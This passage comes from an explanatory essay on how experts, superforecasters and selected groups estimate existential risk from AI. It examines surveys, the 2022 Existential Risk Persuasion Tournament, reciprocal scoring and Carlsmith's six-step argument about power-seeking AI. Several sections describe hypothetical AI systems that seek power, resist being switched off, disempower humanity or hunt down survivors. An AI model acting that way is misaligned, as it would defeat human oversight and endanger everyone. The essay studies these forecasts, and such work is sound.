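It is still useful to compare with other answers from the same sample. When Cybernews asked for the biggest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% chose misuse by people and 28.2% chose structural effects, such as power concentrated in a few companies. Only 20.4% chose misalignment of the AI systems themselves. So roughly half or more of those who gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance must have named something other than misalignment as the biggest risk, although some of them may have meant a catastrophe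 caused by misuse.

The 20.4% is also much higher than any figure the UCL team found. Cybernews seems to have offered a short list of risks, which suggests misalignment to people who might not have thought of it themselves. Two more years of news about AI may also explain some of the difference.

About 30% of respondents called it "very plausible" that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% called it "somewhat plausible". This is the most alarming result, but it is harder to interpret because these phrases are as vague as Michie's "substantial". Respondents could also find a major *risk* very plausible while thinking the disaster itself unlikely.

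### Three selected groups

Groups already interested in the subject give much higher numbers. Three polls from 2026 included at least some such people and asked about broadly similar outcomes.

| Group | Outcome and deadline | Answer format | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit on Existential Security, February | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | Percentage | 59 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
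| Harvard audience before a talk, March | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI if companies proceed largely unimpeded, no deadline | Seven ranges | 89 | Median in the 40–60% range, mean 50.5% |
| The same audience after the talk | The same | The same | 89 | Median in the 60–80% range, mean 56.9% |
| Svenska Dagbladet's Nordic poll, November | Extinction or comparable loss of control from AI, before 2050 | Percentage, though some declined to estimate | 50 | Highest answers 60–80%, others low |

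The Summit on Existential Security is a small, invitation-only conference for people who lead work on such risks. Its organisers asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The question covers nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. The 59 people who agreed to have their answers published gave probabilities from 5% to 95%, so the lowest answer matched the median in Grace's 2023 survey of researchers. The median at the summit was 25%, which is about 0.38% a year if the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100. That is roughly a third of the yearly risk implied by Hubinger's floor.

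Attendees didn't all have the same outcome in mind. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought most of the remaining risk was disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it, even if no humans of today's kind were left.

At Harvard, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, present the argument of his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned and challenged him for about 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, describes the poll. They used Grace's basic wording but told people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention".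 This assumption probably raises the answers because it excludes futures in which governments step in.

Respondents chose from seven ranges, each with a verbal label. The lowest was "under 5%", so nobody could distinguish 3% from one in a million. The middle range, 40–60%, was labelled "roughly a coin flip" and is an easy choice for someone who has no idea.

After the talk, 29 of the 89 people chose a higher range, six chose a lower one and 54 kept the same one. Soares helped to measure the effect of his own talk, and Kestin and Soares concede that people may have felt pressure to give higher answers. The poll shows what people were willing to state minutes after the talk, and nobody asked them again the following month.

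The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet set the earliest deadline of the three. It asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that advanced AI will cause extinction, or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, gave 60–80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. That is equivalent to 4–7% a year, far above the yearly risk implied by Hubinger's lower bound. But the three are colleagues and may have influenced one another, so their answers may not be independent.

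Others in the poll called the risk low and the evidence for catastrophe very weak, and a third group said nobody knows enough to give an estimate. Omni reports no median, and any median would leave out the people who declined. Nearly everyone who saw a question in Grace's surveys answered it, so the people who would have declined in the Swedish poll may be the ones who answer 5% in Grace's surveys.

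### One population, two medians

Grace's critics worried about non-response. Self-selection happens earlier, when people join the group being surveyed, for example by attending a lecture or choosing a career. It is also harder to check. Grace's team could look up the people who didn't reply, but Kestin and Soares had no list of the people who saw the lecture advertised and didn't attend.

Either process can change a median substantially. In an imaginary field of 1,000 researchers, 400 would answer 1%, 400 would answer 5% and 200 would answer 30%, so the true median is 5%. Two pollsters send everyone the same question under different email headings. "Could AI end humanity?" attracts worried researchers, and "The promise of AI" attracts unworried ones.

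| Answer | Researchers | Replies to "Could AI end humanity?" | Replies to "The promise of AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% | 400 | 40 | 40 |
| 30% | 200 | 80 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 | 130 |
| **Median** | **5%** | **30%** | **1%** |

One median is thirty times the other, even though nobody lied or changed their mind. The response rates, 14% and 13%, do not reveal the problem.

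In this example, uneven reply rates lower the median more easily than they raise it. The median rises to 30% only if the most worried researchers are over four times as likely to reply as everyone else, but it falls to 1% if the least worried are a little more than one and a half times as likely. A survey of real researchers would have different thresholds, depending on how many answers fall just above and below the median.

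Selection could also account for the Summit's 25%. The more worried half of the respondents to Grace's latest round would also have a median of about 25%, though for a somewhat different question. The Summit's organisers acknowledge that their sample probably leans towards people who already thought these risks deserved their attention. One critic of the published results added that people were invited partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, and that attendees received essays promoting some of those ideas before the poll. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays. Even if they had, the invitations could still have skewed the sample.

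### Does knowledge bring concern?

The people at the Summit may give higher numbers because they know more. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for a link between knowledge and concern among 111 people with experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors from the NeurIPS conference. Participants rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, then rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale.

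Despite the title, Field didn't report any probabilities, and agreement with a statement is a poor substitute for a probability. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

Participants who knew the safety terms tended to be more concerned. One term was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Familiarity with it had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. Among participants who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off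 an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. But people may instead learn the vocabulary because they are already worried. There is some reason to prefer this explanation, since most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the study, and people presumably apply to it because they care about the subject.

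There were very few of them. Their published average ratings are all consistent with a group of seven people, who gave the "overstated" statement 1.57 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.27 among academics. If these people knew "instrumental convergence" well and the other participants had on average barely heard of it, this group alone would produce a correlation of about −0.2. Almost all of the link between knowledge and concern could then come from this group, with no link among everyone else.

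Field also tested directly whether information changes minds. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is only weak evidence against the idea that knowledge raises concern, because the reading took under five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, about 22 per text.

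The Harvard audience heard about an hour of argument for the danger. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 32 who had known a great deal, seven raised theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Hearing the case for danger evidently can raise a newcomer's stated probability, at least for that evening, but no comparison group heard a different talk.

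Prior familiarity with the arguments had no significant link with the answers people gave before the talk. If the effect lasted, people who had met the arguments years earlier should have arrived with higher estimates than newcomers. Perhaps the effect fades, or people who keep reading find counterarguments. The way the audience formed may also have hidden a real link. Some people come to such an event because they are worried and others because they know the subject, while those who are neither worried nor informed mostly stay at home. Without that last group, knowledge and worry can look unrelated even if they go together in the wider population.

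Knowledge and concern could both come from expecting artificial general intelligence, which gives people a reason to read about it and to worry about it. In the UCL survey, 5% of the researchers who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their worst worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. To find out how much the reading itself contributes to concern, a researcher could give a full course on AI safety to a random half of a group of newcomers, then ask both halves a year later for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI.

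## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either domain experts, recruited for their knowledge of a particular risk, or superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions that could be checked. They wrote down their reasons, argued in teams for months, and could earn money for forecasting well and for persuading others, whereas respondents to most of the surveys described so far answered within minutes and were not asked to defend their numbers.

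The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' judgment would bring the two groups to similar answers, but few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

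### Who took part, and what they did

Accounts of the tournament differ on the size of the two groups. Hadshar gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but also reports answers about AI from 88 superforecasters, so the two group sizes are probably swapped. The Forecasting Research Institute gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

The experts came from several fields, so there were few in each. About 30 answered as AI experts. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, said there were only "10ish" nuclear experts in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024). Two analysts decided who counted as an expert by looking at publications and work history. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of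 the participants. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes his account at length.

Karger's team spent about six months writing definitions, some three pages long. The two main outcomes were extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) and global catastrophe (more than 10% of people killed within five years). Neither covers a future in which people survive under the permanent control of machines, so the tournament measured belief in only one kind of existential catastrophe, extinction.

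It had four stages:

1. Participants worked alone, making forecasts and explaining them.
2. They joined teams made up entirely of experts or entirely of superforecasters, compared answers and revised them.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other.
4. Each team read the written case of another team, and participants made their final revisions.

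McCluskey counted 59 questions. The organisers assigned each person at least 15 to concentrate on and encouraged them to look at more.

The institute kept the questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament because the funders worried that a long discussion of engineered pathogens might give someone harmful ideas. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* explains that the institute asked these questions in separate surveys at the beginning and end. Those estimates therefore didn't go through the months of team debate.

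### Paying for beliefs about 2100

The institute could reward accurate forecasts on questions due to resolve within a few years. But Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, partly because results take so long. The institute therefore used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about years after 2030. It also gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

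In the simplest version, suppose Ana must predict the median forecast of another group, and her penalty is the square of her error. After studying the evidence, she thinks it supports a 3% chance of extinction. If she expects the other group to study the same evidence carefully, she should expect them to arrive at about 3% too, so her best report is 3%. They reason about her group in the same way. The organisers can pay everyone the following week, and Ana doesn't benefit from reporting zero, whereas she would under a Brier score.

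This works if everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, the accurate answer is then a Schelling point, meaning one that people choose without consulting each other because each expects the others to choose it.

But people can also converge on a conventional answer. Suppose everyone privately believes 1%, and everyone knows that newspapers quote 5%. If Ana expects the others to say 5%, she expects a penalty of (0.05 − 0.01)², or 0.0016, for reporting 1% and no penalty for reporting 5%. The others face the same choice. They could all report 5% even though nobody believes it, and nobody would improve their score by being the first to change their answer.

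Reciprocal scoring also gives people a reason to ignore what only they know. If Ana alone has seen evidence that raises her estimate from 3% to 8%, and she can't share it, she will still score best by reporting 3%.

Early evidence on how often this happens was encouraging. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, randomly assigned some forecasters to be scored on their predictions of other forecasters and some on what actually happened. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. However, the researchers could only check this on questions that resolved, where forecasters usually share plenty of evidence that makes the accurate answer easier to guess. They share much less evidence about extinction, so they have less to go on besides a familiar number.

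The tournament used a version that avoids part of the problem. Participants gave their own forecast and separately predicted the forecasts of the experts and of the superforecasters. Ana could write 1% as her belief and 5% as her prediction, and only the prediction affected her score, so she had no reason to distort her belief. But she also had no direct financial reason to think hard about it, and the published medians are calculated from beliefs like hers. Hadshar describes the long-run forecasts as incentivized, which is true only in this indirect sense.

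### The results for each risk

| Risk by 2100 | Global catastrophe: superforecasters | Global catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | about 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | – | 0.01% | – |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | – | 0.0018% | – |
| Other non-anthropogenic causes, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.09% | 0.0043% | – |
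| Any cause | 9.05% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Hadshar gives the superforecasters' medians for every risk but gives the experts' median only for AI. The experts' figure of 0.09% comes from the blog Wash Park Prophet (2023), as does the ratio that implies about 8% for nuclear war. The blog also reports that experts ranked a bioweapon third among the likely causes of a global catastrophe, while superforecasters thought a natural disease was a more likely cause than a bioweapon.

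The group of experts varies by row. The AI row gives the view of about 30 AI experts, and the last row gives the view of all the experts together. The totals are easy to confuse with the figures for AI. Karger confused them in the interview, when he gave the totals, 6% and 1%, as the two groups' estimates of extinction from AI.

Both groups thought an AI catastrophe far more likely than a nuclear one to cause human extinction. For AI, the experts' median probability of extinction was a quarter of their median for global catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was a little under a fifth. For nuclear war, the shares were about 7% for experts and 2% for superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten suggests this may be because people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive a war, while an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

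The superforecasters' medians for the separate causes of extinction add up to 0.47%, less than half of their median for extinction from any cause. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the institute asked about the total separately and medians don't have to add up. Some forecasters may fear AI but dismiss nuclear war, while others do the opposite, so the median for each risk can stay low even if everyone has one large worry. Some may also have had a cause in mind that wasn't on the list, or rounded their total to 1%.

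For extinction from AI, the size of the disagreement depends heavily on the deadline.

| Extinction from AI by | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

In the median forecasts, more than nine-tenths of the superforecasters' estimated risk for the century falls after 2050, compared with a little under two-thirds of the experts'. The experts' annual risk peaks at about 0.05% between 2030 and 2050, then falls to about 0.04%. The superforecasters' annual risk rises from about 0.0015% before 2050 to 0.007% after it. Even the experts' peak is about a twentieth of the annual risk that Hubinger's floor implies.

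The groups put the risk from AI at 0.38% and 3%, but they agreed quite closely on priorities. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different disasters, both gave AI the largest share. In a survey after the tournament, however, superforecasters gave the most to nuclear war when asked to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may regard AI as underfunded at present, even though they think it deserves less than nuclear war overall.

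### The spread behind the medians

The eightfold gap between the groups on AI is small compared with the differences among individuals. The forum post *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* gives percentiles for all participants combined, as annual rates. Over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, those rates give these totals.

| Cause of extinction | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Highest answer |
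|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.0001% | 1% | 37% | 92% |
| Nuclear war | 0.0007% | 0.1% | 4% | 50% |
| Non-anthropogenic, except pathogens | 0.00002% | 0.005% | 1% | 50% |
| Any cause | 0.001% | 2.2% | 49% | 96% |

For AI, the 95th percentile is nearly 400,000 times the 5th. The post doesn't separate the two groups, but the difference between them can't explain so wide a range. If all the lowest answers came from superforecasters, for example, those answers were below the median superforecaster's by a factor of about 4,000, which is hundreds of times the factor between the median superforecaster and the median expert.

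These percentiles exclude answers of exactly zero. Seven people, six of them superforecasters, answered zero for AI. That is an odd answer from someone trained in probability, since it implies certainty that the event can't happen. Perhaps they meant that the chance was negligible.

The institute's margins of error can give a false impression of agreement. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' estimate of total extinction risk is only about twice the lower end. That interval reflects how precisely the tournament measured the median superforecaster's view, and it shows very little about how much superforecasters differ from one another.

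### Why months of argument changed so little

Participants blame the format for some of the failure. They argued mostly in written comment threads, and one described their teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". That participant often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by then. Another kept wanting to set up calls to find the source of a disagreement. Many of the experts also dropped out (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, according to a commenter on the announcement).

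McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the persuasion over too many questions. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few central points, such as how suddenly AI might pass from human to superhuman ability. His main success was with someone who was greatly mystified by how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed them to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of cause and effect, and the person came to think the problem might be solvable. But McCluskey suspected they had other objections that they never got round to describing.

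This fits an explanation that Astral Codex Ten favours, that the arguments were unfamiliar. Many participants had hardly met the case that AI could cause human extinction before, and they had a couple of months to absorb it alongside a dozen other questions. McCluskey spent so much time among people who took AI seriously that he had mostly forgotten that smart people might regard the recent advances as hype, and he had no good reply ready.

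Unfamiliarity does not seem to have been the main obstacle to agreement, because more time and more striking evidence did little to help. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made AI front-page news, the Forecasting Research Institute went back to a few of the forecasters and found that they mostly stood by their answers. In a later project, it gave 22 people much longer to argue, but the concerned group's estimate was still 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Poor discussion probably prevented some people from changing their minds, but better discussion doesn't seem to close the gap.

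The experts may also have been unusually worried before the tournament. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often prioritise existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The organisers also struggled to recruit experts. A commenter suggested that academics who agree to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers are likely to be open to strange ideas, whereas this is a normal hobby for superforecasters.

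This kind of selection probably raised the experts' estimates, but it is unclear by how much. The AI experts' median of 3% isn't high for the field. In 2022, Grace's team got a median of 5% from machine-learning researchers who hadn't volunteered for a tournament. The team's question included disempowerment and had no deadline, so the two figures are roughly compatible. The nuclear experts' 0.55% is also hard to attribute to effective altruism, because Toby Ord, one of the movement's best-known writers, puts the chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only 0.1%. Perhaps people who choose to study a disaster worry about it more, whatever movement they belong to.

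Forecasts of extinction are hard to reward, but the institute paid experts and superforecasters by the same rules, so the incentives can explain a gap between their forecasts only if the two groups responded to them differently. They may have, since superforecasters are used to tournaments where a confident low number on an unlikely event usually wins, and experts might care about their reputations in their own field. Astral Codex Ten doubts that this matters much, because most of the money was for other things and the participants were all clever enough to see that if humanity survived to 2100, forecasts of 0.4% and 3% would score almost the same. That makes deliberate gaming unlikely, though superforecasters could still have given low numbers out of habit from past tournaments.

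A difference in method explains more of the disagreement. Superforecasters tend to start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened, and then adjust it. This is straightforward for natural diseases, and most forecasters adjusted the historical rate downwards because of modern medicine. For AI, they had to decide what counts as similar. Sceptics compared it with the internet, which affected economic growth less than its enthusiasts predicted, and with the long history of exaggerated claims about AI. They also argued that killing everyone would be very difficult, since millions of people live in remote places and humans would fight back. Those who were worried replied that recent progress had been faster than predicted, that an AI could use many methods, including engineered diseases, and that it might only have to succeed once.

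If reliance on base rates explains the gap between experts and superforecasters, the gap should be narrow for risks with a useful historical record and wide for risks without one. The forecasts for global catastrophes fit this pattern. The experts' median is about 1.8 times the superforecasters' for asteroids and other natural causes, twice for nuclear war, and nearly six times for AI. For extinction, which has no precedent from any cause, the experts' median is about seven times the superforecasters' even for nuclear war. That last ratio is based on only about ten nuclear experts, so it could easily be four or fifteen.

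Still, something more general seems to be involved. People who gave high numbers for AI also tended to give high numbers for diseases and nuclear war, which no argument about AI would lead us to expect. Perhaps some people think of civilisation as fragile and others think of it as hard to kill. They would then read the same evidence differently, and a debate about AI wouldn't reach the source of the disagreement. (The correlation could also reflect how people use numbers. Someone who thinks 2% is a way of saying "hardly ever" will use it for every risk. The institute's survey of the public, where changing the answer format from percentages to odds had an enormous effect, makes this hard to rule out.)

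Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive explains less of the gap between superforecasters and experts. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that by 2070 there would be AI able to replace human labour completely, or to transform the world as profoundly. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still about six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. For extinction by 2200, the medians were closer, at 3% and 7%. So even when superforecasters assume such an AI, they think extinction within decades is much less likely than experts do.

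### Do better forecasters give lower numbers?

The forecasts could not be fully checked until 2100, so the institute looked for an earlier sign of whose to trust. One candidate was success at reciprocal scoring, which meant predicting what others would forecast. In both groups, people who did this better gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts had a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts, though that fifth was only five people.

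Superforecasters' higher scores do not show that people who understand the debate better worry less. They outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups predicted the experts about equally well. As Hadshar points out, superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may simply know how their peers think. Anyone whose own estimate is close to the superforecasters' median will also find that median easy to guess, so a low estimate is an advantage whether or not it is correct.

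Accuracy on questions with known answers is a better test. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The total of 172 is much higher than McCluskey's 59, presumably because many questions asked about several dates. The institute published the scores in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes on four measures, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

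| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering dozens of subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, experts gave these outcomes a 24.6% chance and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. AI's gold-level performance at the Olympiad, an annual contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians, surprised both groups most. Neither expected it by that date, though experts thought it nearly four times as likely as superforecasters did. Evidence had emerged earlier that superforecasters were also underestimating the cost of training AI. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35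 million, but by the summer of 2023 a leak had put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million.

The four results aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed several of them. They are good evidence that the experts understood the pace of AI better in 2022, but much weaker evidence that the experts' 3% was a better estimate than the superforecasters' 0.38%. Most participants already expected human-level AI by 2100 and disagreed mainly about whether disaster would follow. A superforecaster could accept having been badly wrong about the Olympiad and still believe that AI capable of winning medals isn't dangerous. The low estimate would be harder to defend for a superforecaster who had based it on the suspicion that AI was mostly hype, which McCluskey says was common.

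Experts were less accurate than superforecasters about climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Experts predicted that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts had also expected faster change than superforecasters in AI, but there change did come quickly, and the experts' forecasts were more accurate.

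The groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The best and worst groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and assuming that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat extending current trends.

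The success of the no-change rule is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from short-run accuracy. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly, so a person could do well on them by assuming that little would change. The same assumption gives a very low chance of extinction every year, including the year in which extinction happens.

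Participants who made more accurate short-run forecasts didn't give higher or lower estimates of long-run risk than the others. The institute sorted participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This weakens the usual argument for preferring the superforecasters' 1% to the experts' 6%, which is that superforecasters have a record of accuracy. On the tournament's own questions, they were no more accurate than the experts, and the most accurate individuals didn't side with them. The result doesn't support the experts' estimate either, nor does it prove that short-run skill is irrelevant to forecasts for 2100. With only 38 questions, many of them related, luck has a large effect on who ranks high, which would hide a modest correlation if one existed.

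More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has, the result will favor the experts' forecast by a ratio of 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favor the superforecasters' only slightly, since they gave that outcome 99% and the experts gave it 91%.

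## Splitting the estimate into steps and locating the disagreement

Two people who disagree about the risk from AI may disagree about whether anyone will build dangerous machines, whether those machines would act against humans, or whether humans could stop them if they did. Nobody can tell which from their overall estimates. Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to make this visible by splitting his own estimate into six steps and giving each a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asked 22 people which news before 2030 would change their overall estimates.

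### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines one route to existential catastrophe by 2070. The route begins with AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make plans to reach objectives, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

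Each of his probabilities assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, so the chance of the whole chain is their product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters to review the argument and estimate the same steps. They first worked alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform and made their final forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith published their median forecasts in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

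| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
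| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters thought the first three steps together were twice as likely as Carlsmith did, but that the last three were much less likely to follow. He gives those a joint probability of about 25%, while their medians imply 0.5%. The fifth step, from a trillion dollars of damage to the end of human control, contributes most to this gap. A trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so damage could grow a great deal before humans lost control, and the superforecasters evidently expected humanity to recover before then.

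Carlsmith regards the last step, unlike the others, as largely a question of ethics, since someone could expect machines to take over and not consider it a great loss. He sees little reason to defer to forecasters about that. But even if we replace their 40% for this step with his 95%, the product of their medians is only 0.5%, a tenth of his overall estimate.

Carlsmith warns readers to treat his numbers as tentative. His central estimate moves between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he has in mind, and when he put low or high values into every step, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. Raising the first five probabilities by no more than 12 percentage points each, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, would double the overall estimate. His estimate had passed 10% by May 2022, about a year after he released the report.

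The superforecasters didn't bring Carlsmith's estimate back down by much, because he found their written arguments largely unpersuasive and had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people consider the risk lower than he does. But he did become somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning.

### What multiplication does to an estimate

When the superforecasters gave a probability for the whole chain, their median was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the steps. Each forecaster may still have been consistent, because the median of the products can differ from the product of the medians. Suppose one forecaster gives two steps 90% and 10%, another gives them 10% and 90%, and a third gives both 10%. Multiplying each forecaster's two probabilities gives 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. But the median for each step is 10%, and multiplying them gives 1%.

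Alternatively, working step by step may push people towards low totals, which critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to write down extreme probabilities, so someone who is nearly sure of a step may write 80% when 95% would be closer to their view. Over six steps, 80% each time gives a total of 26%, while 95% gives 74%. If we split the same argument into twelve steps and the person still writes 80% for each, the total falls to 7%.

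People may also estimate the later steps without imagining that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose a forecaster thinks controlling AI is equally likely to prove hard or easy. If it's hard, each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance, and if it's easy, each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But if the first step has happened, control is probably hard, which makes the other steps more likely. The correct probability of all three steps is half of 0.9³ plus half of 0.1³, or 36.5%.

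A third source of error is that the conclusion can be true even if some of the steps are false. Carlsmith accepts this and calls the product of his probabilities a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. For instance, people might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* suggests that the problem is more basic. The steps describe how a catastrophe would come about, and a reader who doubts any one of them feels safe. Eli would instead ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and compares this to Nate Soares's complaint that there are many routes to catastrophe. The choice greatly changes the estimate. If six things must all happen, each with an 80% chance, the risk is 26% when they are needed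 for disaster and 74% when they are needed for safety.

Splitting up an estimate can also inflate it. A chain of events reads like a story, and each step can seem natural once the reader has accepted the one before. If the right value for each of six steps is 50%, but people answer 70% because the story sounds plausible, the total rises from under 2% to about 12%. Grace's surveys give some reason to take this seriously, since respondents who read about a specific mechanism, loss of control, gave higher probabilities than those who read the broader question. Carlsmith has a similar worry about his own argument, which strikes him as "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such visions of the future usually turn out wrong.

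He still prefers to show the steps. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he replied to critics that not splitting a claim into steps can hide how many things have to happen for it to come true. This is a good reason to look at the steps, but not necessarily a reason to trust the probability we get by multiplying them.

Carlsmith also rewrote the argument with three steps, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check because he deliberately made his answers consistent across the versions. A better check would be to randomly assign half of a large group to the three-step version and half to the six-step version, then compare their overall probabilities.

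### Eight weeks of argument

Months of debate in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament barely narrowed the disagreement over AI risk. The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and much closer supervision. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this second study.

The organisers recruited 11 sceptics from people who had put extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants, whom the organisers expected to give more than 10%, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them. Because the organisers picked the two groups for disagreeing, the gap between them does not measure how divided forecasters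 or experts are in general.

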